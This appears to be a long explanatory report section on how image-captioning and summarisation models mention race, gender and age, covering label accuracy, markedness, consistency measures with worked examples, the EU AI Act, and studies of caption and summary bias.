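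A model can score high on a racial group even when its label for that group is unreliable. LLaVA, the model that matched 99% of East Asian faces in close-cropped photographs, also gave the label "East Asian" to 73% of Southeast Asian faces, 13% of white faces and 9% of Indian faces. Because the test had equal numbers of faces from each group, there were at least 95 wrong uses of "East Asian" for every 99 correct ones, so the label was right at most 51% of the time. The 99% score doesn't measure how often the label is right, which is what someone who hears "an East Asian man" needs to know.

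The racial labels in this test record how annotators perceived the faces, so some of the errors could be disagreements about ambiguous faces. But two of the models shared a training process and differed in the language model they were built on, and they should have made similar errors if ambiguity were the whole explanation. Instead, one labelled 63% of Latino faces East Asian, while the other most often called them Indian or white.

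Gender has the highest scores, but both studies offered only two answers, so no description of a non-binary person could count as correct. The figures therefore leave out the people whom models are most likely to get wrong. Glazko and Mankoff (2025), in *Prompt injections as a tool for preserving identity in GAI image descriptions*, gave GPT-4o, Gemini and Be My AI a photo of a non-binary colleague in a gender-neutral suit and glasses. The tools mostly described the colleague as a woman. Only Gemini used neutral terms, and it stopped after its first description, when asked for a story, a professional biography and a self-introduction for the same person.

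A single photograph doesn't give an error rate, but this one suggests how errors accumulate. If a model misdescribes 2% of people, it will probably misdescribe the same people repeatedly, since their faces and clothes don't change much between photos. For them the error rate may be close to 100%, whatever the average is.

### Removing the labels

Some companies have responded by removing gender labels from their products. In 2020 Google changed its Cloud Vision service, which labels images for other companies' software, to return "person" instead of "man" or "woman". A spokesperson told VentureBeat that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance" and that the labels conflicted with Google's principle of avoiding unfair bias.

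Appearance cannot establish a person's gender with certainty, but the claim that it cannot show what is probable is hard to reconcile with software that matches the recorded gender well over 90% of the time. A better argument for removing gender labels is that the errors fall repeatedly on a small group of people and hurt them more than the labels help everyone else. If a label is right 97% of the time, removing it makes sense when a wrong label does more than about 32 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Removal may be reasonable for software that sorts shopping photos, where almost nobody needs the label, but it is less clearly right for alt text, where the label may be all that a blind reader learns about the person.

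Hanley and colleagues note that Amazon's Rekognition service was still predicting "male" or "female" from faces in April 2021. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that, as part of tighter rules on facial recognition, it would retire features that infer "identity attributes" such as gender and age (Fortune, 2022).

Although Microsoft no longer labels faces by gender, its captioning service still mentions gender, and readers are just as likely to believe a caption. Microsoft's *Image captions (version 4.0)* explains that captions use "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" by default, and that a developer can set an option to replace all four with "person". Microsoft's *Overview* of the service acknowledges that captions sometimes call a man "woman" or an adult woman "girl", and recommends the version with the neutral option as a partial remedy. Microsoft plans to retire that version in September 2028.

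The gender-neutral caption option is a crude fix. "Boy" and "girl" also indicate age, so replacing them with "person" loses the information that the picture shows a child, which "child" would have kept. The option can also leave gendered pronouns unchanged. In *Bug for gender neutral caption*, a user called mm reported getting "a person with her eyes closed".

Microsoft also suggests accepting only captions above a certain confidence score, and recommends 0.4 for an older version of the service. If the score were the probability that a caption is right, this threshold would imply that a wrong caption does only two-thirds as much harm as a correct one does good. But the score applies to the whole caption. In Microsoft's sample output, "a man pointing at a screen" scores about 0.49, and a developer can't tell whether the uncertainty is about the man, the pointing or the screen. To check gender,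 the developer would need a separate score for the word "man".

### What European law covers

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that categorise individual people by their biometric data, such as facial measurements, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban would clearly cover a shop camera that classified customers by race.

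The list doesn't include gender or age, so this ban doesn't stop software from guessing them, though the Act's other rules on biometric systems may apply. The ban also doesn't cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images, so a company can still label photographs by race to check whether its captions treat groups differently.

It is less clear whether the ban covers a model that writes "a Black man" in a caption. The Act defines a biometric categorisation system as one whose purpose is to assign people to categories on the basis of their biometric data. A captioning model is meant to describe pictures, and most of what it describes isn't a person, so its developer could argue that it falls outside the definition. That argument would be hard to make for a model built to report the race of everyone in view.

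The ban doesn't apply to a model that takes someone's race from an article and repeats it in a summary, because the model doesn't infer anything from the person's body. It also doesn't regulate when a known attribute is worth mentioning, so a system could comply and still mention race in every story about a burglary.

### Describing only what is visible

A popular way to avoid guessing is to describe appearance and leave out identity terms. A caption would say "a person with dark skin, long grey hair and a red dress" instead of "a Black woman in her sixties". Most of the screen-reader users interviewed by Bennett and colleagues preferred this approach when the describer couldn't confirm how someone identifies, and some museums recommend it.

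Hanley and colleagues see an advantage in describing appearance and leaving conclusions about identity to the reader. The people in the picture remain free to define themselves, and blind readers can draw their own conclusions, or decide not to, as sighted people do. Those conclusions also stay private. Someone who sees that Facebook has labelled them a man knows that other users may have heard the same label, which can hurt more than a guess that one reader keeps to themselves.

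The main objection is that readers will infer the category anyway. Wan and colleagues' finding that many physical phrases suggest a gender supports this, and a short list of features makes the problem worse. Hanley and colleagues give the example of a description that contains only "person" and "red nail polish". A blind reader can't weigh the nail polish against the face, clothes, posture and much else, as a sighted person would.

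Suppose, for illustration, that half the people in a set of photographs are women, and that 20% of the women and 1% of the men wear visible nail polish. A reader told only about the polish should put the probability that the person is a woman at 0.20/0.21, or about 95%. Mentioning the polish therefore conveys gender almost as effectively as the word "woman". If the person is a man, the description is still true, but the reader will probably think he is a woman.

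Extra details don't necessarily solve this. "Long hair" and "guitar" together may suggest a different gender from "long hair" alone. Whoever writes the description, or the list of permitted words, still influences what the reader concludes by choosing the cues. A describer who selects features because they hint at an identity has in effect stated that identity indirectly. It would be more honest either to use the identity term, if there is good evidence for it, or to choose details for another reason, such as mentioning nail polish because the photo advertises it.

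Hanley and colleagues also question whether "visible" features are as neutral as they sound. If everyone in a society had similar skin, people might have no reason to develop words for skin tone. Describers notice skin tone, and have a scale for it, partly because their societies sort people by race. Mentioning skin tone but not, say, the shape of the ears already reflects racial categories.

Appearance terms can also be wrong. Elobaid's test of skin tone counted an answer as correct if it was within one step of the recorded tone, but the three small models scored only 43% to 54%. On one collection, Qwen 2.5 Omni gave the third-lightest tone for 99.8% of faces. It scored 50% because it was right for everyone with the second, third or fourth tone and wrong for everyone else, including everyone with the two darkest tones. A developer who replaced the disputed label "Black" with this model's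 skin tones would have introduced false descriptions.

Some appearance terms, such as "grey-haired", are safer than terms like "elderly", since some people go grey at thirty. The term "grey-haired" also helps a blind person find someone in a café. But an AI still has to decide whether to mention the feature at all. If a cyclist's race is irrelevant to an article about bicycle hire, her skin tone probably is too.

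### Using what people say about themselves

The person in a picture usually knows their own race, gender and age. An AI can't ask them, as a reporter could, but it can sometimes use a name in the caption, pronouns on a profile or a biography on the same page. These sources are much better evidence of someone's identity than their face.

The difficulty is connecting the picture to the right person. Hanley and colleagues consider using facial recognition to identify someone and then adding what that person has shared elsewhere, such as the gender listed on a Facebook profile. Blind users in Facebook's early tests often asked for facial recognition. The company at first withheld it because of privacy concerns, then offered it to people who opted in, and in November 2021 announced that it was shutting the system down.

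Facial recognition can put pressure on people even when it is voluntary. People who dislike having software guess their gender might feel they had to let it recognise their face instead, and they may want neither. Blind users could also feel they were pushing their friends into that choice. It is less intrusive to use names already attached to the photo. If a user tags a friend called Leila and her profile gives her pronouns, the software can use them without analysing her face.

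This works best for friends, colleagues and public figures, and doesn't work for strangers in a street scene. For strangers, the describer can say "person", use an appearance term, or make an inference that passes the threshold rule and is relevant enough to mention.

A self-description also has an intended audience. Someone may describe themselves as non-binary on a profile that only friends can see, and not want their employer's website to repeat it. Software that copied the description there would do harm even though the description is true. A sensible limit is to repeat a self-description only to people who could already have read it, unless the person agrees to share it more widely.

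In some stories, how other people saw someone matters more than how that person identifies. Suppose police stop a man who describes himself as mixed-race, and a writer is examining whether they stopped him because they thought he was Black. His own description is the right source for his identity, but it doesn't show what the officers believed. The writer needs other evidence for that, such as the ethnicity the officers recorded at the time, and should make clear whose judgement it was.

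## Consistency between groups in image captions

If a captioning system often mentions race when a doctor is Black but almost never when a doctor is white, the difference is noticeable only when someone compares many captions. Researchers have made such comparisons since at least 2016, first with captions written by people and later with captions written by AI.

### Markedness

They were looking for markedness, a term from grammar. English adds "-s" to most nouns to form the plural, so "doctors" is the marked form and "doctor" the unmarked one. In *Marked Personas* (2023), Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky credit Waugh with extending the idea to gender and race in 1982. She noted that masculinity tends to be the default for gender, and that American texts typically don't mention white people's race but often mention everyone else's.

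The default isn't always white or male. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) explains that people mention someone's sex more often when it doesn't fit the traditional idea of the job, as in "female surgeon" and "male nurse". Race can work the same way, which is why "white rapper" is a more familiar phrase than "white guitarist". For age, the default seems to be an adult of working age. "A teenage entrepreneur" and "an elderly driver" are ordinary phrases, but "a middle-aged driver" sounds as if the age must matter.

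Marked groups can also get more description overall. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) examines software that rewrites people's requests for pictures, and measures how much more detail the software adds when a request specifies a culture.

Markedness is a habit, so it doesn't make any particular caption wrong. A writer with this habit tends to mention race too often for one group and too rarely for another. Before testing a system for this habit, a developer has to decide what consistent treatment would look like.

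### Three meanings of consistency

Let *M* mean that a caption mentions a person's race, and *R* that race is relevant to the caption's purpose. The mention rate for Black people, P(*M* | Black), is the share of captions describing Black people that mention race.

The simplest standard is equal mention rates:

P(*M* | Black) = P(*M* | white)

A developer can check this by counting, without judging whether any of the mentions was justified.

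A more demanding standard is equal rates at equal relevance. It compares the groups separately for images where race matters and images where it doesn't:

P(*M* | *R*, Black) = P(*M* | *R*, white)

P(*M* | not *R*, Black) = P(*M* | not *R*, white)

Where race matters to the description, a difference in the rates at which captions mention it means the system leaves it out more often for one group than for the other. Where race doesn't matter, the same difference means the system mentions it unnecessarily more often for one group.

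A third standard, parity within an image, applies to pictures of several people. The caption should label everyone or no one. If *m*ₖ is 1 when the caption mentions the race of person *k* and 0 when it doesn't, a caption for *n* people should satisfy:

*m*₁ = *m*₂ = … = *m*ₙ

Suppose a developer tests a model on 200 images of Black people and 200 of white people. Race matters in 40 of the images of Black people, perhaps because some come from articles about civil rights, and in 10 of the images of white people. The model mentions race this often:

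| | Images of Black people | Images of white people |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 68 of 200 (34%) | 11 of 200 (5.5%) |
| Race matters | 36 of 40 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Race doesn't matter | 32 of 160 (20%) | 2 of 190 (1%) |

Overall, the model mentions race six times as often for Black people as for white people. Some of this gap is legitimate, because race matters in four times as many images of Black people. Where race matters, the model treats both groups the same. Where race is irrelevant, it wrongly mentions race for one in five Black people but almost never for white people.

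The overall rate combines the other two, weighted by how often race matters for the group:

P(*M* | group) = P(*R* | group) × P(*M* | *R*, group) + P(not *R* | group) × P(*M* | not *R*, group)

This gives 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.34 for Black people and 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.055, for white people.

The formula also shows how much of the gap comes from the model. If the model over-mentioned race for Black people only as often as it does for white people, it would mention race in about 38 (19%) of the 200 images of Black people instead of 68. Therefore, about 13 points of the 28.5-percentage-point gap come from the choice of images and about 15 from the model.

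A model with perfect judgement would not mention race at equal rates. It would mention race for 40 of 200 images of Black people (20%) and 10 of 200 images of white people (5%). To equalise the rates, the developer would have to make it omit race from 30 captions where it matters or add it to 30 where it doesn't. Equal mention rates are therefore a poor target, but a large gap is an easy-to-measure sign that something may be wrong.

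A better target is to mention race at the same rate for each group when it is equally relevant, but the result depends on who judges relevance. People who mostly notice race when somebody isn't white may think it matters more often in images of Black people. Suppose the judges in this example decide that race matters in the 32 images where the model over-mentioned it, as well as in the original 40. The model now mentions race in 68 of the 72 images of Black people where the judges think it matters (94%) and in none of the other 128. The figures no longer show any over-mention, although the captions haven't changed. To avoid this, the judges should decide relevance from the purpose of the page, before they see any captions.

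A model that never mentions race would meet all three standards, since its rates would be zero for every group. Consistency therefore can't replace a relevance test. The developer also has to check that the model usually mentions race where it matters.

Parity within an image doesn't require anyone to judge relevance, and readers can often check it. "A Black doctor talks to a patient" fails, while "A Black doctor talks to a white patient" and "A doctor talks to a patient" both pass. But parity doesn't cover pictures of one person, so a system could state race for every portrait of a Black person and no portrait of a white person and still pass. It can also require pointless labels. If a mayor gives a medal to the first Black surgeon to win it, the surgeon's race is part of the news, but parity would also require the caption to state the mayor's race, which is probably irrelevant. Parity works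 best as a default that a writer can depart from when the caption explains why one person's race matters.

The standards need some adjustment for gender because English captions often reveal it through "man", "woman" or a pronoun. The mention rates for men and women may therefore both be close to 100% and hide a difference in emphasis. A developer should also count optional labels, for example by comparing how often "female" and "male" appear before the same job title.

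A caption such as "A man helps an elderly woman" is inconsistent about age because it gives only one person's approximate age. A caption that calls a grown woman a "girl" and a grown man a "man" is also inconsistent, because it uses a child's label for only one of the two adults.

### The habit in human captions

Captioning models learned from large collections of photographs described by people who already treated white as the default. Flickr30K, for example, contains over 30,000 photographs, each with five descriptions by crowd-workers. Van Miltenburg noticed that these captioners seemed not to mention a baby's race unless the baby was Black or Asian. To check, van Miltenburg sorted all 697 images with the word "baby" in a description, and found 606 showing a baby who looked white, Asian or Black.

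| Baby in the image | Images | Images where any captioner mentioned race | Share of images | Share of all descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 504 | 5 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Asian | 66 | 3 | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| Black | 36 | 4 | 11.1% | 4.4% |

These mention rates come close to measuring over-mention, because the captioners saw no article or other context that could have made race matter more for some babies than for others. But only 12 images had a racial label, so the exact rates are very uncertain, and in some of the Asian cases the label described the mother.

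Captioners also agreed with each other less about white babies. When anyone mentioned a white baby's race, only one of the five captioners did. The average was two of the five for Black babies and three for Asian babies.

*Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) compares English, German and Dutch descriptions of the same 1,014 photographs. In all three languages, captioners often mentioned the race or ethnicity of people who weren't white. German and Dutch captioners called someone white only to contrast them with a person of another ethnicity in the same picture. English captioners did the same, with five exceptions. The researchers don't report how often captioners labelled one person in a mixed group and left the white person unlabelled, so these findings don't show whether captioners treated people in the same image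 consistently.

van Miltenburg and colleagues think several things lead captioners to mention ethnicity. White people are the majority in all three countries, so captioners may treat them as the default. Some people in the photographs wore traditional clothes, such as kilts, that are meant to show membership of a group, and captioners picked up on this. Captioners may also mention ethnicity when a photograph is dull, because they have to find something to say and worry that the client will reject a description that is too general.

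The Flickr30K instructions didn't help captioners decide whether to mention a person's race, gender or age. Van Miltenburg and colleagues reproduce the main rules in their later work on how people describe others. Captioners had to write one sentence of under 100 characters, describe the prominent things in the picture and avoid unfounded assumptions. The rules didn't specify who would read the description or why, so captioners had no purpose to judge relevance by.

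COCO, the other standard collection, shows a similar pattern. Its captioners stated race about 18 times as often for people who appeared Black as for people who appeared white. Zhao and colleagues counted racial terms in one part of the collection and labelled skin colour in another, so this estimate assumes that both parts show a similar mix of people. A modest difference between the parts would not explain the gap. If the true share of Black people were twice what they assumed, captioners would still have stated race about nine times as often for Black people as for white people.

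The researchers didn't judge whether race was relevant in each COCO photograph, so the estimate compares overall mention rates. But the captioners described the photographs without any surrounding article, and it is hard to see why race would have been relevant 18 times as often for one group. Most of the gap probably comes from captioners mentioning race when it wasn't relevant.

When COCO captioners called someone white, the same caption also mentioned a person of another race 26.9% of the time. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that captioners see white as the norm and notice race mainly when someone isn't white or when the people in a picture differ in race.

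Human captioners also describe gender and age unevenly. One Flickr30K photograph shows a woman and a bald man facing each other at work. One captioner wrote about "a blond girl and a bald man", using a child's label only for the woman. Another described "a hot, blond girl" being criticised by her boss. Nothing in the picture shows that the man is her boss, so the captioner guessed his status from a stereotype.

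An optional gender label isn't always evidence of bias. Van Miltenburg gives the example of a captioner who wrote "a girls basketball game". The captioner may have thought of basketball as a men's sport or just wanted to give a detailed description. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know how often the same captioners write "a boys basketball game".

In the English descriptions from the three-language comparison, "A young" was the third most common opening, at 223 of 5,070, and no phrase for older or middle-aged people made the top five. Captioners may mention youth more readily than other ages, but the photographs may also show many young people. Calculating a mention rate would require knowing how old the people in the photographs looked.

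### What happened when models learned from them

A model trained on such captions could copy the habit, weaken it or exaggerate it. The direct way to find out is to count how often the model mentions each group's race. Many studies instead measure word associations by looking for words that are more typical of descriptions of one group than of another. A strong association doesn't imply a high mention rate. If a model writes "Black" in three of 1,000 descriptions of Black people and never uses it to describe anyone else, the word always indicates a Black person, but the mention rate is only 0.3%.

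Early studies looked at whether captions mentioned race. Zhao and colleagues trained six captioning systems on COCO, and five never used a racial term. The researchers found that the rarity of such terms in the training captions can't fully explain this. One system never used "Japanese", which appeared 69 times in training, but used "soaked" six times, although that word appeared only 61 times. A possible reason is that these systems learned to write the most likely caption, and captioners who saw the same person rarely agreed on mentioning race.

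van Miltenburg (2020), in *How do image description systems describe people?*, sorted the words that nine other COCO-trained systems used for people. All nine used age words, as in "a middle aged surfer" and "an old lady". Only one used ethnicity words, and it applied them only to Asian people. Two systems mentioned hair colour, but only for women. Three used words such as "beautiful" and "cute", almost exclusively for women and children. This shows which kinds of label the systems used and for whom, but not their mention rates, because van Miltenburg didn't count how many people of each group the photographs showed.

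Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, came closer to testing whether captions mention something equally often across groups when it is equally relevant, though they studied mentions of objects instead of race. They took photographs containing a particular object, such as a tie, and compared how often a captioning system called VinVL mentioned it when the main person looked male or female. A tie may be bigger or more central in some pictures than others, so they adjusted for the size and position of 500 kinds of object.

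After this adjustment, VinVL mentioned ties less often when the main person looked female, and dresses less often when the main person looked male. Some of this was reasonable, because the dress in some photographs of men belonged to somebody in the background. But some captions left out a tie worn by a woman in the foreground, although captions of similar photographs of men included it.

Researchers could test mentions of race the same way by replacing "the image contains a tie" with "race matters in this image". This would be harder because people agree less about whether race matters in an image than about whether it contains a tie. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is worth mentioning is subjective even for objects.

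They also suggest looking for specific demeaning patterns, such as captions that call Black men "boys". An overall count of age words could miss this, because "boy" and "man" both indicate age. A developer has to check whether the system uses the right age word equally often for each group.

### What word associations add

Studies of later models mostly measure associations. CLIP, for instance, only scores how well a phrase matches an image, so researchers can check whose faces best match a neutral phrase such as "a photo of a person". Cheng and colleagues cite research finding that models trained on web data equate whiteness with American identity, which might suggest that white faces would match the phrase best.

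*Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024), however, found that among artificial faces of Asian, Black and white men and women, the neutral phrases matched Asian women best and Black men worst. The phrases didn't mention race, so this doesn't show whose faces CLIP would match better with a phrase that names their race.

The web data used to train such models also associates some groups with crime. Girrbach and colleagues compared their labels for the people in LAION-400M with the images' alt text. People labelled as Middle Eastern were about three times as common in images with crime-related alt text as in the whole collection. Those labelled as Black were about one and a half times as common, and those labelled as white were 22% less common.

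The researchers also looked for topics typical of each group. Most groups had regional ones, such as Bollywood for South Asian people, but white people had generic ones, such as ageing, pregnancy and flowers. The researchers take this as confirmation that white people are the default in the data. None of these figures measures how often alt text states a person's race, since alt text about a robbery can link Black people to crime without containing the word "Black".

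Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested four open models from 2023 that could write freely about a picture. They used an image generator to make 50 sets of four images, with a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman each shown in a nearly identical scene. If a model's text differs within a set, the setting is unlikely to be the reason.

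They found that the models often used "Black" and "African-American" in texts about Black people but didn't use "white" or "Caucasian" for white people. The models also used words such as "urban", "ethnic" and "diverse" more for Black people. These words can act as euphemisms for race, so a developer who counts only racial terms would miss them.

This finding comes from ten scenes that a viewer could interpret as criminal, such as a person opening a window. The researchers combined the models' answers to six requests, only one of which was for a description of the image. In two others, the model had to pretend to be the person shown and describe itself. Two more were for a story or a character's history, and the last was for keywords about how Americans see "people like the person in this image". Race is plausibly relevant to that last request, so the combined answers can't show how often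 the models over-mentioned race in ordinary captions.

Fraser and Kiritchenko also question whether the four texts in a set should be identical. They think race should make no difference to whether a model identifies someone as a doctor or a nurse. They are less sure about stories, since ignoring race can also mean ignoring discrimination. But they doubt that inventing hardship for a fictional character helps anyone much, and it may reinforce a stereotype. Equal rates at equal relevance fits this position well because it lets the model mention race more often when the request makes race relevant.

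In *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested more capable models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They collected 700 photographs of people in seven occupations and had each model describe every photograph 16 times. They then used a method from *Marked Personas* to find words whose frequency differed by a statistically significant amount between descriptions of one group and descriptions of a default group.

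"Asian" was among the most distinctive words for Asian people for four of the six systems. Gemini's list for Black people included "African-American" and "Black". None of the lists for white people included "white", though Gemini's included "blond", which can imply it. GPT-4o's lists for Asian and Black people contained no racial terms. It may have rarely mentioned race, which would make it more consistent but could also mean that it left race out when it mattered.

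The lists are a rough guide, because they count words regardless of meaning. "White" can describe a doctor's coat and "black" a lawyer's suit, which could hide a difference in racial labels. The lists also reflect what was in the photographs. The words for white people included "pasta" and "wig", presumably because the search for white cooks and lawyers returned pictures of pasta and barristers.

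The lists show that the models constantly mentioned gender for both men and women, mostly through nouns and pronouns. "Female" appeared in the women's lists for five of the six models, and "male" in the men's lists for three. This could mean that the models were more likely to add an optional label for women, but a top-ten list doesn't show how often they used either word. One model's list for women included "young", while none of the men's lists did. Huang and colleagues didn't compare age groups, so their study doesn't show whether the women in the photographs were younger.

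Refusals can also make a model inconsistent. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of older open models, reports that four of them answered nearly every question about images of people, but that Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the questions about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people. If a model refuses more often for one group, it will probably also state that group's attributes less often, whatever rule it follows when it answers. A developer should therefore count refusals separately.

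GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now well behind the best models, and the earlier captioning systems are even further behind. These results show how the habit can pass from people to machines, but not how often a current model mentions race. To find that out, a developer would have to repeat the counts from the worked example with that model.

### Is it more informative to name the unexpected?

Some people defend markedness by arguing that it saves words. In information theory, a statement that a reader gave a probability of *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information, so more surprising statements carry more information. Learning that someone has an attribute gives the reader 4.3 bits if they thought there was a 5% chance of it, and 0.07 bits if they thought there was a 95% chance.

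Suppose one doctor in 20 in a set of photographs is Black and the rest are white, and the reader knows these proportions. Stating every doctor's race would give the reader 0.05 × 4.3 + 0.95 × 0.07, or about 0.29 bits per caption on average. Three-quarters of that comes from the captions of the Black doctors, so a describer who labels only them conveys most of the information with a twentieth of the labels. Readers who know the convention lose no information, because they can infer that the unlabelled doctors are white.

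This is a good argument for a particular reader, but the 5% depends on who the describer imagines reading the caption, not on the photograph. A reader in Lagos may expect a doctor to be Black with 95% probability. For that reader, "Black" carries 0.07 bits and "white" carries 4.3, so the describer would have to label only the white doctors.

Captioners in other countries have different defaults. Van Miltenburg and colleagues describe a case in which English-speaking captioners called a woman "Asian" while Chinese captioners called her "middle-aged". When Japanese captioners described photographs from COCO, most of which come from Europe and the United States, they often used words such as "foreign", so the researchers changed the instructions to prevent this. An AI whose captions appear on the web writes for all of these readers, and if it labels only what surprises an American, it assumes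 the reader is American.

The describer may also be wrong about what readers expect. Some 92% of American hairdressers are women, so a reader who knows this learns only 0.12 bits from "woman" but 3.6 bits from "man". The models that Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested, however, usually predicted that hairdressers were male. A model that mentioned gender only when it differed from this prediction might write "a female hairdresser", which would tell this reader almost nothing, and might call a man just "a hairdresser".

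A surprising detail can also be irrelevant. About one person in ten is left-handed, so "left-handed" carries about 3.3 bits of information, but few people think a caption of a doctor should mention it unless it matters. Someone who wants to label race because it is surprising has to explain why readers need to know race in particular. The best answer is that readers would otherwise picture the doctor wrongly, and that this matters to them. That is a valid reason, especially for blind readers, but it should apply whenever readers are likely to be wrong, including when the person is white.

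If a system mentions race when it is unexpected, it should describe white rappers as white more often than white guitarists, and it should mention the race of a white runner in a group of Kenyan marathon runners. If it labels Black people in every setting and white people in none, surprise doesn't explain its behaviour.

Mentioning a person's race, gender or age only when it is unexpected can also reinforce the expectation. If a reader hears "a Black doctor" for some doctors and "a doctor" for all the others, each unlabelled doctor confirms the assumption that doctors are white. The newspaper study from Saxony supports this concern, since readers there became less worried about immigration after their newspaper began naming the origin of German offenders as well as foreign ones.

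The argument has another weakness when a describer also follows a relevance rule. Readers can take a missing label to mean "white" only if captions always label people who aren't white. If a describer leaves out race when it isn't relevant, an unlabelled person could be of any race. In the worked example, the model leaves race out of 132 captions of Black people and 189 of white people. A reader who assumes everyone without a label is white will be wrong about 132 of 321 people, or 41%.

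The problem gets worse when a model is better at judging when race matters. A model that mentioned race in exactly the 50 images where it matters would leave it out for 160 Black people and 190 white people, so the same reader would be wrong about 46% of these people. A publisher could tell readers not to infer anything when a caption leaves out race, but that may not be enough. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites experiments in which masculine words made listeners think of men, even after they were told that the words covered everyone. A longer description that readers can open is more reliable, because they don't have to guess what the short caption left out.

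## What summaries keep and drop

An AI summarising a text can often take a person's race, gender or age from the source instead of guessing. But leaving a word out of a summary can make the rest of the sentence false.

If researchers find that an exercise programme halves the number of falls among people over 75, a model that writes "The exercise programme halves the number of falls" applies the result to 30-year-olds, whom nobody tested. An omission can also remove the point of a story. If a manager is accused of dismissing a 58-year-old because he wanted "a younger team", a summary that mentions only the dismissal leaves out the alleged discrimination.

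Keeping an attribute can change the meaning too, because each word in a summary gets more attention. A 900-word profile of a councillor might mention once, in a paragraph about her childhood, that her parents came from China. If a 30-word summary begins "A British Chinese councillor", readers may think the profile is about her ethnicity.

### Age in medical reviews

*LLMs Do Not See Age* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models keep information about age in medical summaries. Age matters there because a treatment that is safe for adults may harm children. The study used 44 systematic reviews, papers that combine the findings of existing studies on a question. Fourteen were about adults, 15 about children and 15 about older adults.

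The researchers gave a model the abstracts of the studies in each review and asked it to write the review's abstract. They then compared the age terms in the model's abstract with those in the human reviewers' published abstract. They tested GPT-4.1 Nano (a small OpenAI model), Qwen2.5-14B (an open model) and Longformer (an older system for long documents).

Each model received two prompts. The regular prompt didn't mention the patients. The "age-aware" prompt added that the studies involved a particular population, such as adults, and told the model to keep this in mind.

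The researchers calculated two main scores:

- The retention score is the share of age terms in the published abstract that the model's abstract keeps.
- The hallucination penalty is the share of age terms in the model's abstract that match nothing in the published one.

Two terms match if they are identical or if software rates their meanings as similar enough.

Suppose a published abstract contains five age terms: "older adults", "aged 65 and over", "mean age 74", "women over 80" and "care-home residents". The model's abstract contains four: "older adults", "aged 65 and over", "care-home residents" and "young adults". It keeps three of the five original terms, so its retention score is 0.60. One of its four terms has no match in the original, so its hallucination penalty is 0.25. The researchers' overall score is retention minus this penalty, or 0.35 here, minus a further penalty if the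 summary is too long. The overall score can't fall below zero.

The published definition of the hallucination penalty doesn't fit all the results. A share can't exceed 1, but Qwen's average penalty reached 2.06 for children's reviews. The code outline in the appendix divides by the number of terms in the published abstract instead, which would explain this. In the example, that would change the penalty to 0.20 and the overall score to 0.40. The retention scores don't have this problem:

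| Model | Prompt | Children | Adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Regular | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Age-aware | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Regular | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Age-aware | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Longformer | Regular | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Longformer | Age-aware | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

With the regular prompt, all three models kept the smallest share of age terms in the reviews about adults. This fits the habit of treating adults as the default age, but the researchers didn't investigate the cause.

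Telling the models which age group the studies covered didn't reliably help. GPT-4.1 Nano's retention for adult reviews fell from 0.81 to 0.62. The model may have left out the age group because the prompt had just stated it. Qwen's retention for adults rose from 0.78 to 0.93, but its hallucination penalty also rose, from 0.74 to 1.14.

These changes are uncertain because there were only 14 adult reviews. If GPT-4.1 Nano had gone from keeping every age term to keeping none in just three of them, its average would have fallen by slightly more than 0.19. The researchers tested whether results differed between models, but not between prompts.

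A general measure of summary quality would not have shown the fall. GPT-4.1 Nano scored 0.83 for adult reviews with both prompts on BERTScore, which compares the overall meaning of two texts. A developer who wants to know whether summaries keep people's ages has to check for ages specifically.

The study's main weakness is treating the published abstract as the standard of relevance. Human reviewers may leave out an age that matters because they have limited space. If a model includes an age group that appears in one of the studies but not in the published abstract, the method counts it as a hallucination, even though the model didn't invent it. The method also gives every term equal weight. In the example, dropping "mean age 74" does little harm, but dropping "aged 65 and over" could change who receives the treatment. Nor does the method check whether the summary attaches each age to the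 right finding, so a model could swap the results for children and adults and still get a perfect score.

All three models were small or old even when the study appeared, and today's best models are far more capable. The figures show that this kind of omission happens, but they don't measure how often current models make it.

### Swapping names in news articles

The retention scores can't show that a model treats adults and children differently, because the reviews themselves differ. *Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2023) shows how such comparisons can mislead. Of the gendered words in two standard collections of news articles, 62% were male in one and 74% in the other. Articles with more male words were more often about sport, and those with more female words were more often about family.

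Researchers built a deliberately sexist summariser that favoured sentences with male words in articles about sport and sentences with female words in articles about family. On a test that expects male and female words to be equally common, it scored 0.02 on one collection of articles, where 0 means no bias. A summariser that picked sentences at random scored 0.15. The random one scored worse because it reproduced the imbalance in the articles, while the sexist one happened to offset it by picking more sentences with female words from the family articles.

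Steen and Markert changed the gender of the people in news articles and kept everything else the same. They took 683 articles in which human annotators had marked every reference to each person. Software then replaced first names, pronouns and titles, so that "Mr" became "Ms" wherever it referred to the chosen person. They made 20 versions of each article for each of two tests. In one test, half the people in every version were male and half female, while in the other, everyone in a version had the same gender.

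Steen and Markert use the mixed versions to test for inclusion bias, which means that a person's gender affects whether they appear in the summary at all. They compare the odds of inclusion for men and women. If a model includes 50% of the men and 40% of the women, the odds are 1 and 0.67. The ratio is 1.5, and subtracting 1 gives a score of 0.5. The seven models they tested scored between 0.00 and 0.04. When they told one of these models to focus on women, its score rose to 0.71, so the test can detect a bias.

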